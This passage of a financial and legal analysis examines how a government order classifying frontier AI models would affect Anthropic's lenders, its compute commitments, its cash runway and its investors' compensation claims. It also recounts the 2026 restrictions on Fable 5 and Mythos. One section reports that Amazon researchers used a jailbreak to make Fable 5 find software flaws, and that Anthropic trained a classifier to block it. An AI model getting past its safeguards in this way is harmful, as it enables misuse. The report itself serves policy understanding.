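| B | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | No |

The A1 and A2 lenders must be repaid before the B lenders get anything. Broadcom also provides them with a backstop, a promise to cover part of their losses. If Anthropic defaults, Broadcom can take over the lease or arrange a sale of the racks. Money from a sale goes to the A1 and A2 lenders, and Broadcom pays whatever they are still owed, up to a reported limit of $29 billion. Broadcom puts up no cash at the start. It takes the risk because it earns money on the chips, and because lenders trust its long record more than Anthropic's short one.

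The B lenders accepted the risk of Anthropic's default without that promise, in return for 2.75 percentage points more interest than the A2 lenders. The size of the extra interest gives a rough idea of how likely they thought a default was. If a default left them with nothing, the extra interest would make up for an added chance of default of about 2.5% a year. That figure has to cover every cause, including a price war, a better rival and bad management, so the lenders can hardly have thought a classification order was likely.

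### Who would lose if the rent stopped

Anthropic's shareholders would lose money first, on the day the market learned of the order. The lenders would still be receiving rent then, and might be for some time, because Anthropic could pay it from its cash and short-term investments, which Tully puts at $122 billion before the listing.

If Anthropic stopped paying, the lenders' losses would depend on what the racks sold for. The table below assumes this happens at the worst moment, when all $34.5 billion has been lent and none repaid. It excludes interest and legal costs, and amounts are in billions of dollars.

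| Racks sell for | B lenders lose | Broadcom pays | A1 and A2 lenders lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 2.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 20 | 4.5 | 10 | 0 |
| 10 | 4.5 | 20 | 0 |
| 0 | 4.5 | 29 | 1 |

The B lenders lose everything if the racks sell for $30 billion or less. Below that price, Broadcom bears nearly all of any further loss. The A1 and A2 lenders lose money only if the racks are almost worthless or Broadcom cannot pay.

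Ordinary lenders protect themselves by holding collateral that other firms want, but that protection is weakest when one law affects a whole industry. If the cut-off applied only to Anthropic, the racks would probably sell well, because other developers are short of chips. Google, which already runs its own models on TPUs, would be an obvious buyer. A cut-off covering every American developer would be much worse for Broadcom and the B lenders, because all the likely buyers would lose their commercial customers at the same time as Anthropic.

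Separate loans finance the buildings. Five project companies borrowed about $15.2 billion to build data centres with 1.43 gigawatts of capacity for computing equipment. The loans range from $1.3 billion for the Abernathy site to $5.7 billion for the Meridian Arc site. The project companies lease the finished space to Fluidstack, a data-centre operator, which provides it to Anthropic. Rent therefore passes from Anthropic through Fluidstack and the project companies to the lenders.

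Google supports these loans much as Broadcom supports the chip loans. At Lake Mariner, a $3.2 billion project by the developer TeraWulf, Google can either pay missed rent and take over Fluidstack's lease or make a termination payment that goes towards the debt. In return, Google received rights to acquire TeraWulf shares. Google's support for each building begins only when that building's lease starts, so until then the lenders depend on TeraWulf to finish construction. The lenders charge 7.75% interest, and Epoch AI suggests that the rate reflects possible construction delays and the limits on Google's support.

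If Anthropic stopped paying for this space, Fluidstack would be affected first, because it would still owe rent under an initial ten-year lease but lack the income to pay it. Google would then cover part of the missing rent, and the rest would fall on the project companies' owners and then on the lenders, who have a claim on the buildings. These lenders would probably recover more from a sale than lenders with a claim on racks of one company's chips, because a building with a large power connection is useful to more tenants and ages more slowly.

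Google and Broadcom are exposed to Anthropic in three ways, because they support its loans, bought its shares in November and supply it with computing equipment. They could probably survive a loss on Anthropic, but they would then be reluctant to support the next developer's loans. Broadcom, Apollo and Blackstone describe the chip financing as the start of a programme for more than 20 gigawatts by 2028, including capacity for OpenAI. Epoch AI concludes from these arrangements that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on the growth of frontier computing. That conclusion depends on continued market growth, which a full cut-off would end.

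### What Anthropic has promised to pay

Anthropic will get most of its future computing through contracts to rent capacity from cloud companies or lease equipment. Tully counts seven such contracts, worth $630 billion in total. About 70% of that, or $441 billion, is non-cancellable, so Anthropic owes it whether or not it uses the capacity.

Other published totals run from $276 billion to $901 billion, though all come from the same prospectus and its amendments. Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, counts only minimum payments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, gives one figure for cloud computing and a higher one that adds chip leases. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, gives a total in between. The highest total comes from the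 November 10 amendment, which EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) summarises.

| Total, in billions of dollars | Counted by | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 276.2 | Sean | Minimum payments to three cloud companies |
| 475 | Kahn | Cloud computing from all the main partners |
| 567 | Forlini | Compute spending, as an upper limit |
| 630 | Tully | Seven service contracts and equipment leases |
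| 750 | Kahn | Cloud computing and chip leases, as an upper limit |
| 900.9 | EconoTimes | All purchase and lease obligations, up to 2045 |

The totals differ partly because they cover different dates. Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026) reports that the accounts for June 30 included about $265.6 billion in minimum purchases and about $321.4 billion in leases that had not started yet, or $587 billion together. Contracts that Anthropic signed or changed after June added about $245 billion, bringing the total to $832 billion. Later contracts and leases already running may account for most of the remaining gap to $900.9 billion. This reconciliation is rough, because Global Data Center Hub warns that the prospectus's measures overlap. Even the highest total may be incomplete, since Anthropic's first filing omitted an estimated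 $125 billion to $150 billion of TPU computing for 2028 to 2031 from its table.

For a company without customers, the dates of the payments matter more than the total. Of the $900.9 billion, $70.7 billion is due in the 12 months after September 2026. That is slightly more than a year's revenue at the third-quarter rate, and much more than the roughly $40 billion a year that Epoch AI estimates Anthropic was spending on compute. Another $381 billion is due by the end of 2030, and nearly all the rest between 2031 and 2045.

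Sean points out that Anthropic pays the cloud companies only as they deliver capacity. A supplier whose customer was losing all its sales would probably stop building for it and look for another tenant, so many of the later payments might never come due. Some contracts are also easy to end early. SpaceX's computing contract with Anthropic costs $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, or up to $45 billion in all, but inter.capital notes that either side can end it with 90 days' notice. Anthropic's firm obligation is therefore less than $4 billion.

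Power contracts are harder to get out of. Some last 20 years and require Anthropic to pay whether or not it uses the power or the computers, with no limit on the fuel costs it must cover. Global Data Center Hub says that the chips can secure a chip lease, but a gas plant built for these data centres has no such fallback.

Anthropic might still be bound by these contracts after a classification order. American courts sometimes excuse a party when a government order makes its obligations impossible to perform or the contract pointless. But Anthropic could still pay rent and use the computers for research, so suppliers would have a good argument that the contracts remained in force. Finance leases also commonly require payment whatever happens to the tenant's business.

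In June 2026, Anthropic's customers had contracts for about $10.8 billion of future purchases, according to Kahn, less than 2% of the $587 billion that Anthropic had promised its suppliers. "We must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to meet these commitments, the company wrote in its prospectus. Amodei has said that Anthropic plans for growth near the 10th percentile of what it expects, so that it could still pay if demand fell short. That plan allows for slow growth, but hardly for an order that ends its commercial sales. OpenAI is in a similar position, with chip and data-centre commitments of more than $665 billion, according to a July report cited by Deutscher.

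### Whether investors could claim compensation

The US Fifth Amendment bars the government from taking private property for public use without just compensation. Shareholders who lost most of their money because of a classification order would surely seek compensation under it, but most of the Supreme Court's decisions are against them.

The closest case is *United States v. Central Eureka Mining Company*, which the Supreme Court decided in 1958. In 1942, the War Production Board had ordered gold mines to close so that miners and machinery could go to work that mattered more to the war. The owners sued and lost because the government had not occupied or used the mines. The Court reached a similar result in *Andrus v. Allard* in 1979, over a ban on selling objects that contained eagle feathers, including objects that people already owned. The government owed the owners no compensation because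 they could still keep the objects or give them away. A developer in a full cut-off would also keep its model and lose only the right to sell it.

Developers have arguments on their side. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can count as property, and a model's weights are very valuable trade secrets. Since *Penn Central v. New York City* (1978), courts have also weighed how much money a rule costs the owner and how far it upsets investors' reasonable expectations. The cost to developers would be very large. Investors' expectations help their case less, because anyone who bought Anthropic shares in November 2026 could have known that the government had suspended foreign access to two of the company's models that June.

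The claim would be much stronger if the government took the weights or the data centres for its own use. In *United States v. Pewee Coal* (1951), the Court required compensation after the government seized a coal mine and ran it to avert a strike. An order that only forbade sales would look more like the gold mine case, while one that also made the developer work for the government would fall between the two cases.

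Even a winning claim would normally belong to the company, and shareholders would benefit only through their shares. A federal appeals court relied partly on that rule when it rejected a shareholder's suit over the government's 2008 rescue of the insurer AIG. If the developer had gone bankrupt, its creditors would collect first. Lenders and suppliers would have little chance of suing successfully on their own behalf. In *Omnia Commercial Company v. United States* (1923), the government requisitioned a steelmaker's entire output, including steel that another firm had a contract to buy. The Supreme Court held that the government had frustrated the contract without taking it, so it owed the buyer nothing.

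Only patent applicants can claim compensation under the Invention Secrecy Act, and only after the patent office finds that the invention would otherwise qualify for a patent. If the applicant and the agency that requested the secrecy order cannot agree on a sum, the agency can pay up to 75% of what it considers fair, and the applicant must sue for more. Shareholders cannot claim because they are not applicants, and a developer could at most be paid for a few withheld patents.

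Congress could write compensation into the law that authorised classification, and investors would have good reason to lobby for that. Without such a provision, any compensation would come too late to pay for training. The owners of the gold mines waited 16 years for a court to rule on their claims.

### Whether a government guarantee would keep lenders willing

Lenders do not need Anthropic to have commercial customers as long as somebody reliable promises to pay. Broadcom's backstop is already a promise of this kind, and a guarantee from the US government would be safer than Broadcom's. With a government guarantee, lenders could finance chips for a classified model at rates close to what the government pays, and Anthropic could borrow more cheaply than it does today. If the guarantee also covered existing leases, Broadcom, Google and the B lenders would be protected from the effects of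 a classification order.

This is a good answer for debt, but the guarantee would cost the government much more than Broadcom's backstop has cost Broadcom. A guarantee costs little while the borrower will probably pay. After a full cut-off, Anthropic would have no commercial income, and once its savings ran out the government would have to pay the rent, either through the guarantee or by buying the company's services. In a frontier-only cut-off, sales of older models could cover some of the rent for a while, so the same guarantee would cost less.

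A loan guarantee would also do nothing to attract shareholders, who profit only if the company grows. In 2026, shareholders put more than three times as much money into Anthropic as the lenders agreed to provide for its chips and buildings. To replace that money, the government would have to pay for the research directly or offer contracts profitable enough to make people want to buy shares.

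## How long training could continue without sales

Anthropic had about $249 billion in cash and short-term investments after its stock market listing in November 2026. If it then lost every commercial customer, that money would last about 19 months with its computing bill still quadrupling each year, or about five years with no further growth in the bill.

### The runway formula

Suppose a developer has cash K, and its computing costs C dollars a year on the day sales stop. If spending grows by a factor g each year, then after t years the developer is spending at a rate of C × gᵗ a year. Adding up that spending until the money runs out, after T years, gives:

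K = C(g^T − 1) ÷ ln g

Here ln is the natural logarithm. Solving for T gives:

T = ln(1 + K × ln g ÷ C) ÷ ln g

If spending does not grow, the cash simply lasts K ÷ C years.

With round numbers close to Anthropic's, cash (K) is $200 billion and annual spending (C) is $40 billion. If spending quadruples each year, K × ln g ÷ C is 6.93, so T is ln 7.93 ÷ ln 4, or about 1.5 years. The cash lasts 2.2 years if spending doubles each year, and five years if spending doesn't grow. If half the spending served customers and the developer could stop paying for that half, C would be $20 billion, and the cash would last 1.9 years with spending quadrupling each year.

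### The latest figures

*Anthropic*, by the investment research firm Sacra, lists $95.6 billion of cash and $36.3 billion of short-term investments on September 30. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company expected to keep about $117 billion from the November share sales after fees. The total is about $249 billion.

This total leaves out three sources of money that Anthropic might lose along with its customers. Anthropic has an unused credit line of $14.8 billion, but lenders can often refuse new loans to a borrower whose business has collapsed. Google may invest another $10 billion if certain conditions are met. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google can tie its funding to revenue targets. Broadcom has agreed to lend up to $42 billion towards chip rent, at 9% interest that Anthropic adds to the debt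 instead of paying in cash. Even if Anthropic received all $67 billion, it would last only about two months at fourfold growth.

For C, Sacra puts third-quarter spending on compute and infrastructure at $9.863 billion, or $39.5 billion a year. That rate is an average for July to September. If spending has kept growing fourfold a year since mid-August, it had reached about $60 billion a year by early December, and the cash would last 16 months instead of 19.

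Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $16.956 billion and its adjusted operating income was $2.463 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026). The difference, $14.5 billion, is what the company spent, excluding share-based pay and donations. Subtracting compute leaves $4.6 billion for staff and other costs, or $18.5 billion a year.

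Part of that goes to the cloud companies that resell Claude, and those payments would stop if sales ended. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates that these companies keep 20% to 40% of the price. Since nearly half of Anthropic's revenue comes through them, their share would be roughly $7 billion to $14 billion a year. That leaves $5 billion to $12 billion a year for salaries, offices and everything else. The calculations below assume $10 billion a year, with no growth. Anthropic also gave staff shares worth about $1 billion in the third quarter, so replacing all such grants with cash would add about $4 billion a year.

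With a fixed cost of S dollars a year for staff and other expenses, the formula becomes K = C(g^T − 1) ÷ ln g + S × T. This can't be solved for T with ordinary algebra, but a spreadsheet can find T by trial and error. The table shows how many years $249 billion would last.

| Yearly growth in compute spending | Compute only | With staff and other costs | With those costs, but half the compute dropped |
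|---|---|---|---|
| Fourfold | 1.6 | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| Threefold | 1.9 | 1.8 | 2.4 |
| Twofold | 2.4 | 2.3 | 3.1 |
| None | 6.3 | 5.0 | 8.4 |

These figures exclude interest on the cash. At an assumed rate of 4%, interest would bring in about $10 billion in the first year, roughly enough to pay the staff, and less as the balance fell. It would therefore help most in the slow-growth cases.

If compute spending quadrupled each year, staff costs would shorten the time Anthropic could keep training by only about two weeks, because compute would soon cost far more than staff. By the time the money ran out, Anthropic would be spending on compute at a rate of more than $360 billion a year, and it would have spent about $77 billion in the last three months.

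OpenAI would probably run out of money sooner. It plans to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026. If that spending grows steadily at the usual threefold yearly rate, it will reach about $82 billion a year by the end of 2026. If OpenAI still had $100 billion then, somewhat less than the $137 billion it raised during the year, it could pay for about nine months of compute at the same growth rate, not counting salaries.

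### How much Anthropic could stop paying for

The last column of the table assumes that Anthropic could drop half of its compute immediately, which its contracts probably rule out. Half of today's bill, growing fourfold, would come to about $43 billion in the first year, but Anthropic's early-November filing lists $69.8 billion of payments due in the 12 months after September 2026.

According to EconoTimes, Anthropic had committed $895.4 billion by early November, but about $213.8 billion of that, or 24%, is in agreements that it can still end or that depend on conditions not yet met. If the same share of the first year's payments is not firm, the remaining firm payments come to about $53 billion, which is still more than the $43 billion.

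Anthropic also has short-term capacity that it need not renew. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) attributes about $5 billion of third-quarter spending, half of the compute bill, to this capacity. Not renewing it would avoid new costs but would not reduce the $69.8 billion, which counts only what Anthropic has already agreed to pay.

The payment schedule gives another estimate of how long the money would last. If Anthropic signed no new contracts and paid what it owed, its payments after the first year would average about $116 billion a year until the end of 2030. With another $10 billion a year for staff and other costs, $249 billion would last about 2.3 years. If Anthropic could end 24% of the commitments, with the cuts spread evenly over time, the money would last about 2.9 years. Both periods would be shorter if it also had to take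 capacity under agreements that set no fixed sum, which EconoTimes says could cost another $150 billion to $175 billion.

So the contracts would prevent a quick cut in spending, but without new ones the bill would grow less than fourfold a year after the first year. If Anthropic used all the computing supplied under the contracts for research, it would spend about $186 billion on research compute over two years, compared with $214 billion if research spending started at half of today's bill and quadrupled each year.

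### Moving customers' chips to research

Anthropic could use that much computing for research only if it could reassign the chips that now serve customers. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI divided its 2025 compute about evenly between research and inference. A developer with that split could double its research compute by moving all its inference chips to research. If research compute grows fourfold a year, it doubles every six months, so the move would provide six months' growth without renting more chips.

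More generally, if research already uses a share r of the chips, moving the rest puts the developer ahead of schedule by:

time gained = ln(1 ÷ r) ÷ ln g

Anthropic expected to spend 60% of its compute money on research in 2025. At that share, moving the chips that serve customers to research would gain about four and a half months of normal growth in research compute. If research took only a third of the money, the gain would be nine and a half months. The gain is also longer if research compute normally grows more slowly. A developer that doubles its research compute each year, for example, would gain a full year from one extra doubling. In every case, the developer gains only once, because it then has no more chips to move from customers to research.

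A developer that moves chips to research cannot also save money by giving up those chips. But it could keep its total bill level for six months while moving chips to research as needed. After that, research would use all the chips and the bill would start growing again. This plan would provide the same computing power for research as dropping half the chips and then renting replacements, and it would cost Anthropic only about $5.5 billion more. Contracts that the company cannot cancel would therefore do little harm if it could actually use the chips.

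Anthropic could not transfer all of its serving compute to research, partly because cloud companies use some of the chips to serve Claude to their own customers. Epoch AI notes that a developer may not control those machines. It estimates that they made up roughly 10% of Anthropic's compute in 2025, and the share may have grown since. If research started with half of all compute and Anthropic could not move 10% to 25% of the total, the gain would be three and a half to five months instead of six.

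The location and type of the hardware matter too. In a big training run, thousands of chips exchange data constantly, so they work best close together on a fast network. Some of Anthropic's chips are already grouped this way. Epoch AI estimates that an Amazon campus in Indiana held about 700,000 Trainium2 chips for Anthropic at the end of 2025. Others are more scattered. The five data centres that Fluidstack is arranging for Anthropic have different owners and range from 168 to 430 megawatts, according to Epoch AI. Anthropic also uses chips designed by Nvidia, Amazon and Google, and software tuned for one kind needs work before it runs well on another.

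Small or scattered groups of chips are still useful for research, because final training runs use only a minority of R&D compute. Researchers can run many experiments at the same time at separate sites. They also need inference to test models and generate synthetic training data, and chips that have been serving customers can do both.

Security rules could be the largest obstacle. A contractor that handles classified information needs cleared staff, approved buildings and authorised computer systems, and ordinary cloud data centres often serve many other customers. If the government classified the model Anthropic was developing, the rules would cover the company's research chips as well as the chips it wanted to move. A six-month wait for approval would cost about $20 billion in rent at the autumn rate and delay work on the classified model by as much time as the extra chips could save. A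 new law could let a developer keep using its existing sites while it improved them, but that would weaken the protection that classification was meant to provide.

### If older models stay on sale

In a frontier-only cut-off, the developer keeps some of its customers. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was equivalent to $68 billion a year. If half of its compute, about $20 billion a year, serves customers, and the cloud companies take about $8 billion more, about $40 billion a year is left for research, staff and other costs. That is a margin of 59%. PitchBook estimated a margin of 44% for the second quarter, which would leave only about $30 billion.

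The next table shows the number of years before the money runs out, starting with that $40 billion and $249 billion of cash. It assumes that the cost of serving customers rises and falls with sales, that staff and other costs stay at $10 billion a year, and that research compute starts at $20 billion a year. The rates at which sales change are also assumptions, since no developer has yet had to rely on income from older models for years.

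| Sales of older models | Research spending quadruples yearly | Doubles yearly | Stays level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grow 50% a year | 2.4 | 4.9 | No limit |
| Stay level | 2.3 | 3.8 | No limit |
| Fall 25% a year | 2.2 | 3.5 | 13 |
| Fall 50% a year | 2.2 | 3.4 | 10 |
| Fall 75% a year | 2.1 | 3.3 | 9 |
| End at once | 2.0 | 3.1 | 8 |

If research spending grew fourfold each year, keeping every present customer would let training continue only about three months longer. A research bill that starts at $20 billion a year would reach $320 billion after two years, and $40 billion a year would cover an eighth of that. Before the order, Anthropic could expect to pay such bills from future sales growth and from investors who believed in that growth. A frontier-only order could remove much of that growth and investment while leaving present sales untouched.

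If the developer's research spending grew more slowly, sales of older models would cover more of its costs. If research spending stayed level, Anthropic could cover its costs from present sales indefinitely. Even if those sales fell by half each year, the money would last ten years.

Sales could fall quickly, because customers who pay for what they use provided 79% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to Sacra. Contracts offer limited protection. At the end of September, customers had agreed to future purchases worth $13.8 billion, enough to cover about four months of Anthropic's compute bill, and some of those contracts may depend on access to new models. The steeper declines in the table are more plausible if only one company is cut off, because its rivals would keep selling better models.

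### A developer inside a profitable group

A developer with a rich parent company would reach a spending limit rather than run out of money. Suppose the parent can give its AI laboratory F dollars a year from other profits. If the laboratory's annual bill starts at C dollars and grows by a factor of g each year, it reaches F after T = ln(F ÷ C) ÷ ln g years and then stays there.

For example, a laboratory might spend $40 billion a year, as Anthropic does, and have a parent that can spare $140 billion a year. That is a fifth of the nearly $700 billion that the largest cloud and internet companies expected to invest in 2026. The laboratory would reach this limit in 11 months if its spending quadrupled each year, or in 22 months if it doubled. It could then keep spending $140 billion a year for as long as the parent's other profits lasted. Anthropic could spend at a higher rate than that for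 a few months before its money ran out.

The example probably overstates how much a parent company would provide. These companies invest mostly to serve customers, including cloud customers, and would be unlikely to give all of that money to a laboratory with nothing to sell. However, a group such as Google already owns many of its chips, so its laboratory could use idle ones without paying rent. Epoch AI estimates Google DeepMind's computing capacity at the end of 2025 at about 1.6 million H100 equivalents, close to OpenAI's 1.7 million and above Anthropic's 1.2 million. Google DeepMind's parent could also keep it running after OpenAI and Anthropic had spent their savings.

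### Earning money without selling access

A developer might sell other products made with its model. Anthropic has begun some work of this kind. Sacra describes an internal life-sciences laboratory where about 950 copies of Claude searched biological data for 21 hours and helped identify an enzyme system. Anthropic also has a 15-person team that designs chips with Claude's help. But the company has not reported significant revenue from scientific research or announced a chip-design product.

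The main difficulty is time. A new drug usually takes about a decade to reach patients, and a new chip takes years to design and manufacture, so neither would earn much within the 19 months that Anthropic's cash would last at fourfold growth.

Financial trading would bring in money faster, and a developer whose rivals had only older models might have an advantage. Jane Street, one of the most profitable trading firms, earned about $20.5 billion from trading in 2024. That would pay for about six months of Anthropic's computing at the autumn rate. A developer could also make money quickly by selling programs written with its secret model, as any other software company would.

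A strict classification order would forbid all of this internal use because it would limit the model to people with a government purpose, which would exclude the developer's own traders and chemists. Even a looser order would raise the question of whether a molecule or program the model produced was itself classified. Internal use could replace a large part of a developer's sales only if Congress wrote the law to allow it and research spending grew slowly enough to leave time to build new businesses.

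A developer could also use its model to make research cheaper, which is more realistic because it needs no new customers. According to Podcast Digest's *Inside Anthropic's $100 Billion AI Compute Commitment*, Anthropic's finance chief, Krishna Rao, said the company could earn billions of dollars more in revenue if its employees stopped using its models. Anthropic evidently thinks this internal use is worth more than those sales. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as a plan to have models speed up the research that produces better models. If they made each dollar of research compute twice as productive, the gain would equal another six months of fourfold annual growth. A classified model could still do this work if the developer's researchers had clearance.

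### Training without users

Customers give a developer information as well as money. They report mistakes, rate answers, try tasks the developer never thought of and find ways around its safeguards. Anthropic also trains on consumers' conversations if they allow it, though by default it does not train on business customers' data. Even when the company cannot read that data, it can see which models businesses choose and how much they use them. In the third quarter of 2026, slower sales growth was an early sign to Anthropic that its models might have become less useful than OpenAI's.

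A developer's own staff could replace only some of this. In May, Epoch AI estimated that Anthropic had about $14 million of revenue per employee. Its run-rate revenue that month was $47 billion, which implies at most about 3,400 employees. If a serious fault appears in one conversation in a million and each employee holds 50 conversations a day, the staff would encounter it about once every six days. Sacra counts roughly 40 million smaller customers, who would encounter it about 40 times a day if each held one conversation a day.

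AI agents could hold millions more test conversations, but they might miss problems that only strangers with unexpected aims would find. A classified model would also not need to be as robust to strangers, since the developer would know everyone who used it. And developers can train models with almost no input from users on tasks where a computer can check the result, such as writing a program that passes its tests or a correct proof.

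Nobody knows how much losing users would slow research. If it made each dollar of research compute 10% less productive, the developer would fall about four weeks behind at a growth rate of fourfold a year. The damage could be greater in work such as writing or medical advice, where success depends on people's judgement. If the cut-off covered only frontier models, the developer would still learn from users of its older models, but they could not show it the faults of the new ones.

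### The inputs that matter most

How long the cash lasts depends more on the growth rate than on the amount of cash or the size of the starting bill. With staff and other costs included, Anthropic's cash lasts 1.6 years at fourfold growth. Doubling the cash to $498 billion would extend that to 2.1 years, and halving the starting bill would extend it to 2.0. With the original cash and starting bill, slowing growth to twofold would extend it to 2.3 years, and stopping growth would extend it to five.

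Fourfold growth is an average since 2023, and the rate has varied. Anthropic's compute spending nearly tripled between the first and third quarters of 2026, from about $3.4 billion to $9.9 billion, an annual rate of more than eightfold. But Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute (yet)* suggests that growth in OpenAI's computing capacity is already slowing, from threefold a year towards 2.5-fold. Frontier developers' computing capacity has been growing faster than the world's total supply of AI computing, so its growth must eventually slow unless chip production speeds up greatly. At 2.5-fold growth, Anthropic's $249 billion would last two years.

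A developer without sales could choose to grow its compute even more slowly, but its rivals might not. If two developers started with the same amount of compute, and one doubled it each year while the other quadrupled it, the first would have a quarter as much as the second after two years.

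## What the sales restrictions of 2026 showed

Four times in 2026, either Anthropic or the US government kept the most capable models from some or all customers. Anthropic's revenue and valuation still rose over the year. But each restriction either was short or left most products on sale, so these cases only partly show what would happen if commercial sales ended.

| Start | What customers could not buy | Who could not buy it | Length | What stayed on sale |
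|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | Claude Mythos Preview | Everyone outside a selected group | About two months, until a similar model went on general sale | All other Claude models |
| June 12 | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Foreign nationals by law, everyone in practice | 18 days | All other Claude models |
| July | Restricted models from Anthropic and OpenAI | Firms without White House approval | No announced end | Models on general sale |
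| November | New Anthropic frontier models | The general public | No fixed end | Existing models |

### A model for selected customers

In April, Anthropic decided that Claude Mythos Preview was too dangerous for general sale because it was unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. The company offered the model only to organisations that could use it to repair important software before attackers found the flaws. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* names eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, JPMorganChase and Microsoft, and mentions more than 40 others.

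These customers paid $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. That was five times the price of Claude Opus 4.8, which WaveSpeed's *Mythos Pricing and Access* (2026) describes as the most capable model then available to ordinary buyers. Anthropic could therefore earn the same revenue from a fifth as many tokens. However, the price is weak evidence of what restricted customers will pay, because Anthropic first gave them up to $100 million of free use. That is about $2 million per organisation, and less than 1% of Anthropic's revenue from April to June.

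Anthropic later extended the programme to about 150 more organisations, for a total of around 200. To replace the $68 billion a year that Anthropic was earning by the third quarter, they would have to spend an average of $340 million a year each. A few customers already spend that much, since the five largest paid an average of about $1.7 billion each in the first nine months of 2026, but 200 such customers would be hard to find.

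Anthropic did not need to pay for training without commercial sales, because it kept selling its other models to everyone. While its best model was off the general market, its revenue more than doubled in the second quarter, and investors put in $65 billion in May. Investors also had reason to think the restriction would be short, because Anthropic had signalled wider access. On June 9 it released Fable 5, a model of the same class with safeguards against misuse.

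### The directive of June 12

Fable 5 was on sale for three days. Anthropic released it together with Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards that only a small group of partners could use. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company received a letter from the Commerce Department on a Friday afternoon. The letter barred all foreign nationals from using either model, including those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic.

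Sales to Americans remained legal, but the order took effect immediately and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, as *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explained. The company therefore switched off both models for everyone. A developer that could sell only to people with security clearance would find it even harder to check who was eligible.

The letter was an "is-informed" letter, in which the department tells one company that it needs a licence for particular exports. According to Just Security, the department often sends such letters privately to firms that sell chips or chipmaking equipment to China. They usually concern particular buyers, but this one covered every foreigner in the world. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls the letter the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier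 model.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) gives the letter's two legal grounds. One was a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other was a regulation that lets the department require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that a product will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

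Both grounds were open to challenge. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had said that remote use of software was not an export if the customer did not receive the underlying technology or source code, and customers of Fable 5 received only answers. Congress was also considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that some lawmakers thought it lacked that power. The ban on use by foreigners inside the country relied on the idea of a "deemed export", under which showing controlled technology to a foreign national counts as exporting it. Tech Policy Press points out that it is debatable whether existing law extends this idea to the use of a model.

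A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive. Anthropic complied within hours and sent technical staff to Washington to negotiate, so its sales stopped long before any court could decide whether the order was lawful. A weak legal case for a restriction therefore gives a developer little financial protection. Anthropic also got far less notice than the seven or eight months that an ordinary federal rule might allow. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and did not have to, according to S&P Global (2026).

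### The government's reasons and Anthropic's objections

The directive followed a report by researchers at Amazon, a large investor in Anthropic that also sells rival models. They had found a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets past a model's safeguards, and used it to make Fable 5 identify flaws in software. The risk-analysis firm RANE (2026) reports that this made the White House worry about China's access to the model. *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos'* (Kim, 2026) reports that Reuters obtained the letter, in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited possible use by Chinese and Russian military intelligence.

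Anthropic replied that the jailbreak worked only for a narrow set of tasks and had revealed nothing dangerous. When it tested other models on the flaws in Amazon's report, several weaker ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, also found them. In one case Fable 5 had written code to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tried could do the same, even its small Haiku 4.5. The company said that applying this standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments". It did support letting the government block unsafe models, but under a law with clear and fair procedures.

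Anthropic had an interest in playing down the danger, but other researchers could repeat its comparison with models sold to the public. *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that dozens of security executives also signed a letter calling the capability a normal feature of any model built to write secure code. The government published no contrary evidence when it issued the order.

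Some critics thought the government was punishing Anthropic. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, recounts an earlier dispute in which the company refused to let the Pentagon use its models for any lawful purpose, because it wanted to exclude autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. President Trump told federal agencies in February to stop using Claude, and in March the Pentagon declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk", which also barred defence contractors from using its models on government work. Anthropic lost much of its government business but kept its commercial customers, the reverse of what classification would do. Its revenue more than doubled in the following quarter, so the government cannot have been a very important customer.

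### How the models came back

On June 26, Lutnick let a list of trusted American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure use Mythos 5 again. The permission also covered their foreign employees and Anthropic's. Fable 5 remained unavailable to everyone, although it had much stronger safeguards. The government evidently cared more about knowing who the users were than about which version they used. A market for classified models would probably work similarly.

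On the same day, another developer, which Mayer Brown does not name, released new models first to a small group of partners. The government had requested this limit but had not issued a second order. The developer called it a short-term step towards wider release.

The department lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests, to block Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. The classifier also blocked harmless coding requests more often, which made the product slightly worse. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to important new models, staff to work with its testers, and a "significant compute allocation" for testing and research.

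Anthropic could negotiate because the government objected to a flaw that the company could fix. If officials classified a model because of what it can do, better safeguards might not satisfy them, and the developer would have less to offer in return for permission to sell the model.

### What the directive cost in sales

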